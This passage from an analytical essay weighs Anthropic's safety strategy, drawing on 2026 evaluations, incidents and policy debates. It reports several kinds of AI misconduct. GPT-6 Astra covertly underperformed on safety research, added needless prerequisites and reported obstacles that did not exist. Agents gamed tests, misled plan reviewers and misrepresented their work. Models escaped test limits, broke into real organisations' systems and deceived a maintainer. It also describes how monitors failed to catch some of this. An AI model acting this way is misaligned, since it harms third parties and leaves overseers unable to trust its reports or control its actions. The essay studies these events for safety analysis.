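A model can score well just by learning the benchmark, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The leading method still beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, the gains also persisted in tests with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to draw out bad behaviour. The gains did not carry over when the agents worked against a single benchmark instead of several.

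Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose ideas. They produced 30, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. It may be more surprising that the agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

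Anthropic hopes to have each model help align its successor, and one experiment came closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already had some alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap on audits covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 per cent. Drake Thomas had asked whether an AI could help to align one a little cleverer than itself, and it looks as if it can for failures that people already know how to measure. In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they also outperformed human researchers.

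An optimist infers that much of alignment work will soon be cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid each researcher. A pessimist answers that every success depended on a good test that somebody had already built, and that nobody can score the failure MIRI fears. Chen and colleagues concede much of this. They say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the repairs survive heavy further training on other tasks, and they note that no benchmark exists for new or rare failures.

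On both accounts, agents should do well wherever there is a score to improve. On Anthropic's account, the repairs were somewhat more likely to carry over to hidden tests and larger models, so the study should slightly raise confidence in that account. But the largest jump in size was from 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 14 billion. Neither model could overpower anyone, so the result is little evidence about the step that worries MIRI, which is the step to a model that could.

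The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck, but some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The monitors caught these cases, and none became a reported method. Nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### System cards, risk ratings and METR's reviews

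Developers publish a system card with a major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to its card, it behaved better than any earlier Claude model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees that it looks highly aligned by the standards of language models. He repeats Anthropic's warning that the most aligned model so far can also be the most dangerous when it fails, because people will give it more important work and watch it less. He also warns that a model may look aligned without being so. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Its card mostly contained what Mowshowitz expected, and it cheated only 12 per cent of the time on a test called HoneyBench, less than its competitors.

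Anthropic's overall estimate of the danger has risen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 the rating was "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), traces the change to staged tests designed to bring out bad tendencies. In these tests the newer Mythos 5 misrepresented the quality of its own work and got around the limits of its test environment. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. It also refused some permitted tasks because it judged them unethical.

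Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still calls the risk low, for several reasons. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. Its case against unnoticed misalignment rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is good evidence only if new models resemble them. MIRI denies that this resemblance will hold in the step to superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges the weakness, listing among the report's limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

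METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

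METR has been less easily satisfied on the separate danger of AI automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of very low risk. METR published a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to private data. It agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

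Optimists can argue that outside reviewers have checked Anthropic's judgement and largely upheld it. That bears on whether Anthropic can be trusted to report honestly, but matters much less for how hard alignment is, because MIRI does not claim that the models of July 2026 were about to cause a catastrophe. Good system cards are likewise consistent with both the optimists' view and MIRI's. In a November post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

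### Tests that reached real people

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Each was taking a test of hacking ability built by the same outside company, with the usual safeguards switched off. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

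Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts for these cases missed one. This fourth case came to light in August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

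In the January case, the model accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026) recounts that the model tried eight times to abandon the exercise, could not, and then looked for another way to finish, breaking into an outside organisation's machine. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1 per cent of the passages in its written reasoning. Anthropic said this case worried it less than the others, and that many of these behaviours had changed considerably as its training changed. It blamed biased reasoning and recklessness for the harm in the four cases.

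An optimist sees a faulty setup and a model with false information about where it was, while a pessimist notices that the models kept settling on whichever belief let them finish the task. Anthropic first took something like the optimist's view in public. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked this back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

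Misconfiguration is a weaker excuse for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In late July it ran one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that in 10 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, but a human reviewer rejected the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, having made 43 runs in total. The other six models accounted for the remaining one, in 79 runs combined.

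Anthropic and AISI then investigated why. Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI found that it kept going even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people who had no part in the exercise. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the harm and often treated real targets as simulated.

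The comparison with the other models supports Anthropic's account. If models in nearly the same position behave so differently, the result probably depends on how developers train them, as Amodei claims in his second premise. But Anthropic had already assessed Mythos 5 and given it to selected partners before AISI's test exposed the behaviour, which weakens the case for relying on Anthropic's carefulness. The incident is close to neutral as evidence about whether alignment is solvable, since on both accounts some models will pursue a task recklessly.

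### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during another test of hacking ability. METR investigated afterwards and, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

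Amodei says the swarm behaved like a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He thinks a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He refuses to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The incident persuaded him that AI development should slow down, but he still believes careful developers can make AI safe.

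A pessimist would point out that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company to learn about a scorer, which fits MIRI's warning that training can teach a model merely to satisfy its graders. Reward hacking is also the failure that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired most completely, closing 96 per cent of the gap, but they did so in a model with 2 billion parameters. That repair is very weak evidence about whether anyone could have trained the same tendency out of OpenAI's agents.

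In one of two Anthropic studies relevant to the incident, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. Researchers can therefore reproduce at least part of the problem in the laboratory, and Amodei's case that extra time would help depends on their being able to do so.

The other study, which Kinne (2026) criticises in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, tested whether models fail the same way each time or in scattered ways. Failures became more scattered as tasks got harder. The study concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that held, it would count heavily against MIRI, whose scenario needs a system that pursues a wrong goal steadily. Kinne objects that the method works only on tasks with a known right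 answer, not on open-ended work. One would also expect scattered failures from a system that isn't yet good enough at hard tasks, and a system able to overpower people would have to be good at them. Scattered error doesn't describe 700 agents joining one attack either, or a model that repeats the same attack in 83 per cent of replays.

The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports MIRI's account, because an unplanned kind of failure appeared as the agents became more capable. But it is a single event, and OpenAI had left in the test all the pressures that a more careful developer might have removed.

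### Poor work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported the most awkward finding for the companies' plans. On safety and alignment tasks, GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the researchers presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when they presented it as safety research. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

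Astra's underperformance was also hard to detect. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Among requests from OpenAI staff, Astra's chain of thought contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety and alignment requests, against 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. OpenAI thinks the true rate of underperformance may be higher.

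Marcus Williams, describing the research, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks Astra probably treats the tasks as sketchy but avoids refusing openly. Two results support his view. The gap shrank substantially only after the researchers removed every session in which the model's reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, and an instruction to be careful widened it by half. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, suspects that safety research resembles the requests a model has learned to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an open refusal. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. MIRI's Nate Soares called the result an emergent surprise. He said it showed that the developers had no idea what was going on inside the model, and that it was time to back off.

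Mowshowitz also relays a complaint from Keltan, a MIRI employee, that Astra puts subtle mistakes into his MIRI work but not into his work for a youth arts charity. Keltan finds Claude eager to help with the MIRI work. His complaint is weak evidence because he is one user and admits to disliking OpenAI, but he began complaining in September, before OpenAI published.

Of all these findings, this one probably comes closest to the three-to-one ratio in the worked example. The hope that AI will do much of the alignment research depends on models that work honestly and monitors that notice when they don't. Astra fell short on both. Williams added that misalignment may become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms, which is close to what MIRI expects training to do. But if excessive caution is the whole explanation, the ratio should be lower, because developers can probably correct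 caution once they know about it. OpenAI's researchers found the problem by ordinary means. They switched models on a project that had been stuck for days with Astra, saw it move quickly, and then ran a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues' Claude agents showed no obvious reluctance to do alignment research, although nobody gave them matched capabilities tasks for comparison.

David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI and went public with his objections. In Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson calls alignment a science problem and says the trouble is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort. Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't particularly worried about extinction. Robinson's judgement carries some weight because he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and had no attachment to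 MIRI's conclusion.

### Two errors in counting the evidence

It is a mistake to count every failure as proof of doom. Anthropic's four incidents involved four models, but they shared an evaluation partner, a false statement about internet access and a task that rewarded persistence. Somebody who gives MIRI's account a 50 per cent chance and triples the odds after each incident ends at almost 99 per cent. If the four incidents amount to one observation, the same person should end at 75 per cent, or lower if that observation justifies less than tripling the odds. The number of known failures also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it went back to its transcripts, and a company that searched less would have had fewer failures on record.

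The opposite error is to count every repaired failure as proof that repair will keep working. A repair may remove only the signs of a tendency that the test could detect, so the results on the hidden benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study are better evidence than the ten improved scores. Even if a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, one can be only about 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3 per cent of situations like those tests. That estimate doesn't cover situations in which the model could get away with misbehaving, which developers can't safely test.

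## Judging whether a leading company changes what others do

Training its own models carefully doesn't make other companies' models safer unless those companies copy what Anthropic does. The case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on Amodei's third premise, that a careful company which succeeds commercially changes how the others build. Judging that premise requires finding out what rivals and governments did after Anthropic acted and estimating what they would have done if it had never existed.

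### How leading could buy influence

Amodei describes several ways the race to the top works. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them, and the public can oversee AI better when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks. He gives the most detail about recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each one who accepts to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody coordinates it.

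Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a long-standing part of Anthropic's reasoning about how it can influence governments. The company reasons that leading on AI gets it included in policy discussions in Washington, where it can argue for rules that match the danger.

Amodei writes that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", since a leader has more influence over the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In October he had made the case for leading more strongly, calling the forces behind the race "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. So for the strategy to make AI safer, the extra influence Anthropic gains by leading has to outweigh the harm of speeding up the field.

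The recruiting story is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't say which practices or companies he means, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz, who likes the mechanism, worries that candidates may cite a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, giving rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about it. A rival could also talk more about the practice without doing more of it.

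In the best-documented example, customers rewarded companies with weaker safeguards, though some customers surely value safety. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them. Amodei himself says competitors sometimes win business by advertising models that are more permissive about biology.

### Giving Anthropic the right amount of credit

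Rival companies adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it did, but in *Two Anthropics*, the blogger Dubach points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused them to, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators.

Anthropic may also have only sped up a practice that other companies would have adopted anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside evaluators cut a company's chance of a serious accident from 4 to 3 per cent a year. If rivals would never have let evaluators in without Anthropic's example, Anthropic deserves credit for a reduction of one percentage point in every year that follows. If rivals would have let evaluators in a year later anyway, it deserves credit for that reduction in one year only. Most of the examples below are probably closer to the second case.

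### Scaling policies

The best historical evidence for the race to the top is the spread of policies like the RSP. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. In June 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published scaling policies and gave independent researchers advanced access to their models, although no federal law required it.

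Even without Anthropic's example, some companies would probably have published similar safety policies within a year or so. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the idea at the time, and the British government had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Still, the order of events suggests that the others copied Anthropic. Anthropic gave them a worked example, and a company that has seen a rival accept written limits will find it harder to call such limits impossible.

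In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of every Claude model, and Anthropic was a much smaller company than either of the rivals that followed its example. Anthropic's clearest success in influencing other companies therefore came while it was behind, which is a problem for the claim that influence depends on being in front.

If rivals copy Anthropic when it strengthens its safety commitments, they may also copy it when it weakens them. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its RSP and, according to one of its critics, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside that policy. Amodei now argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He uses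 this to argue for legislation, and it also implies that companies copying each other's promises can't replace a law.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, in the first of his pacing essays, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company that day. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomed supportive posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The letter asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and that no company base their pay on what they find.

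It is hard to believe that Altman would have made his pledge that day without Amodei's essay. The companies' later actions are more informative. In mid-October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

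OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

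Anthropic's example led its main rival to make a promise in a day and adopt a weaker version of the practice in about two months. Anthropic itself needed some pushing. Reuters reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Without Anthropic, other people would still have been asking for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that companies often let outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that several researchers and organisations had long objected to this. Such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. When Apollo published the paper in late September, it had been preparing to become an embedded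 evaluator for a couple of months, so it had probably started before Amodei's essay. After that summer's incidents, some company would probably have let evaluators in before long. I would guess Anthropic brought the practice forward by several months and made its first version more thorough.

### California's law and export controls

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But California's legislature had already approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Newsom had vetoed it. The same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills, so California would very likely have tried again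 without Anthropic. The company's support may have mattered most to Newsom, who could now cite a frontier developer that was willing to accept the rules.

Anthropic also fought to protect such laws. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that in May 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, which annoyed the White House. The Senate later removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. The fight had looked closer in the days before the vote, but the margin makes it hard to argue that one company decided the result.

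Anthropic deserves less credit for export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. The United States imposed its main controls in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. Amodei has since defended them, even though Anthropic depends on industry partners who disagree. In November 2026 he was still asking Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and to end remote access from China to data centres. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes him, as Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI*. If governments listen to companies that matter commercially, they will listen to Nvidia too.

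Anthropic's commercial importance has not protected it from the federal government either. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the Accord is voluntary and signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

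CNBC traces the idea of outside evaluators from Amodei's essay to Altman's endorsement and then to Trump's support, which makes it the best example of Anthropic influencing a government that disagrees with it. But it is the only one of Amodei's proposals in the Accord, and it required nothing of the government. Amodei had also wanted governments to help control the pace of AI, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". Separately, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. After the summer's incidents, the White House would probably have wanted some voluntary agreement anyway, so the clause on evaluators may be Amodei's only contribution to the Accord.

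That clause may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said it was honouring the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Dave Karpf (2026) objects more broadly to leaving such rules to the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is currently winning.

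### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, many of whom had treated the company as an ally, were furious. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

They compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluation and override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was "a strong federal law", so the dispute was largely about whether this draft was strong enough to justify overriding state laws. Mowshowitz reproduces a reply to the main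 criticisms by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team.

| Issue | Anthropic's October draft | The critics' objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | States lose working laws in return for a weak federal one | Anthropic will revise the wording and leave states a larger role |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge | In an emergency the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards | The power needs guarding against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses it |
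| Threshold for blocking | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The Hugging Face attack would not have met it | Anthropic took the figures from California law and agrees they may need another look |
| Evaluators | They certify themselves, and the companies may pay them | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | Anthropic is working on requirements for evaluators |

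Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, one of the draft's critics, called it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other frontier companies had, Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He saw a respectable reason for its weaker shutdown power, since a president could abuse a stronger one against a company he disliked. After the events of February and June, Anthropic had grounds for that fear. Mowshowitz concludes more harshly that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on security and on auditors' access to information, and it let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally.

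Cimino's best defence is that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill unless it limits regulation by the states or the federal government. If so, a bill without such limits might never pass. That argument weakened after the November elections, which gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January.

If Anthropic hadn't existed, the FRONTIER Act would still have been before Congress, but lawmakers who wanted something weaker would have had no text from a company with a reputation for safety, so Anthropic's influence could have done harm here. By 30 November, though, Amodei had moved much closer to his critics. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. Some of these changes may already have been coming, since Cimino had said that the ideas about pacing were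 too new to include in the draft. But over those six weeks, it was mostly outsiders who changed what Anthropic did.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The draft also led to the most useful public argument about the company's record. On 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to the criticism did not address the main issue, and asked what the company really was. He listed nine things it had done that he thought were hard to reconcile with its mission. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said had hurt it commercially while making AI safer. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *I take responsibility*, and Mowshowitz reproduces most of it.

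Four of Calvin's items concern Anthropic's efforts to build faster: its in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research, and its report that Claude now leads 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. He defended two more items, the new RSP and the weaker compliance framework, by saying the company needs flexibility. The last three are the letter to Congress that blamed the summer's hacking incidents on misconfiguration, a remark after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled these better and took responsibility for them.

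Amodei's own list includes SB 53, the biological filters, his June essay arguing that the government should be able to block model releases, the clash with the administration in February, and Anthropic's support for export controls. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, publishes long reports on the risks of its models, and has given 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. It probably gave up the most by delaying Mythos. Anthropic had models of that class in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

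Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were a large sacrifice for Anthropic, though he suspects that circumstances forced some of them. But the two lists are mostly evidence about Anthropic's character, meaning its willingness to give something up for safety. The race to the top also needs others to follow, and by that test Amodei's list is less impressive. By his own account, Anthropic is still the only frontier company he knows of that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Rivals use its biological filters against it in their sales pitches. OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz, is withdrawing its support for export controls. Rivals have been much quicker to copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework or promising to admit evaluators, which suggests that the race to the top is weakest where safety requires the most sacrifice.

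### What spreads, and what spreads with it

One of the critics' two main objections is that the standard others copy is too low. The practices that have spread so far mostly make companies test their models, write down their plans and let outsiders look. None of them would stop a company from training a model that nobody knows how to align. Anthropic's own practice is also weaker than what Amodei wants the law to require. For example, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve its successors, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90. Some politicians reject the whole approach. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's November proposals by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

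How much this objection matters depends on how hard alignment is. If the optimistic or intermediate case is true, better testing at every company could prevent many accidents, and even a few months' head start would be valuable. If MIRI is right, the same practices would make today's models better behaved but do almost nothing to reduce the main danger.

Mowshowitz raises the other objection, that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race towards superintelligence as well as the race to the top. When Anthropic releases a better model, its competitors have a strong commercial reason to catch up and a weaker one to copy its safety reports. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was also developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

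Amodei replies that a leading company's influence on others is worth speeding up the AI race. But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei himself admits a company can also race to the top from second place. If a close second keeps most of the influence, Anthropic could give up the lead and do less to speed up the AI race. The evidence is thin. Others copied Anthropic's scaling policy when it was behind, and it got Altman's pledge on evaluators when it was ahead. Two cases can't show how much influence comes from leading, especially since the summer's incidents had made OpenAI unusually willing to make promises. Someone who shares Amodei's view of alignment but thinks that leading adds little influence should want Anthropic to stay near the frontier without trying to be first.

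## Judging whether Anthropic could and would use a lead for safety

Amodei wants Anthropic in front because a leader has more influence over other companies. Many of Anthropic's defenders have another reason, probably the strongest for wanting a careful company ahead. A leader can slow down when AI becomes really dangerous, while a company level with its rivals would be overtaken if it did. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, and using it means pausing for safety work until the others catch up. Alexander's Plan C depends on using a lead this way.

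In this argument, the safety benefit of a lead is the product of three estimates: how long the lead will be when AI becomes dangerous, how much that time would improve safety, and how likely the company is to use it that way. If any of these is close to zero, the lead does little or no good, as when a company with a year's lead would never pause, or when one that sincerely promises to pause has a rival a week behind.

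### An outsider's reconstruction

Amodei's essays explain Anthropic's strategy as the race to the top. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), instead tries to infer the strategy from the company's conduct. On this reading, Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses up its lead on alignment research. After that, it finishes the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gambles on a pivotal act that stops anyone else from building reckless AI.

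This is an outsider's reconstruction, and the evidence supports some of its three steps better than others. Anthropic is certainly moving fast, and its own policy now allows for something close to a pause that depends on having a lead. The last step fits the evidence worst, because Amodei writes that it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention, and he wants a law against it. Anthropic may also have less of a plan than its critics assume. Mowshowitz answers "The Plan is No Plan" in *AI #196* to those who accuse the company of planning to hand control to AI.

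CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but lists six points in its favour:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few plans for it that anyone has laid out in full.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best one available.
- People today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.
- Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
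- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last two points are about influence and would hold even if Anthropic's lead were only a day. The second is an odd defence of a plan that includes a pause for alignment research, since a company would have no reason to pause for that research if misalignment posed no danger. The third will persuade only people who already trust Anthropic with power, which is Buterin's complaint about such plans. The first and fourth support the lead argument because they give reasons to prefer that Anthropic leads.

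CA23 first makes a practical objection: as things stand, Anthropic won't have much of a lead to use up. CA23 estimates the lead at less than a month.

### Weeks or months

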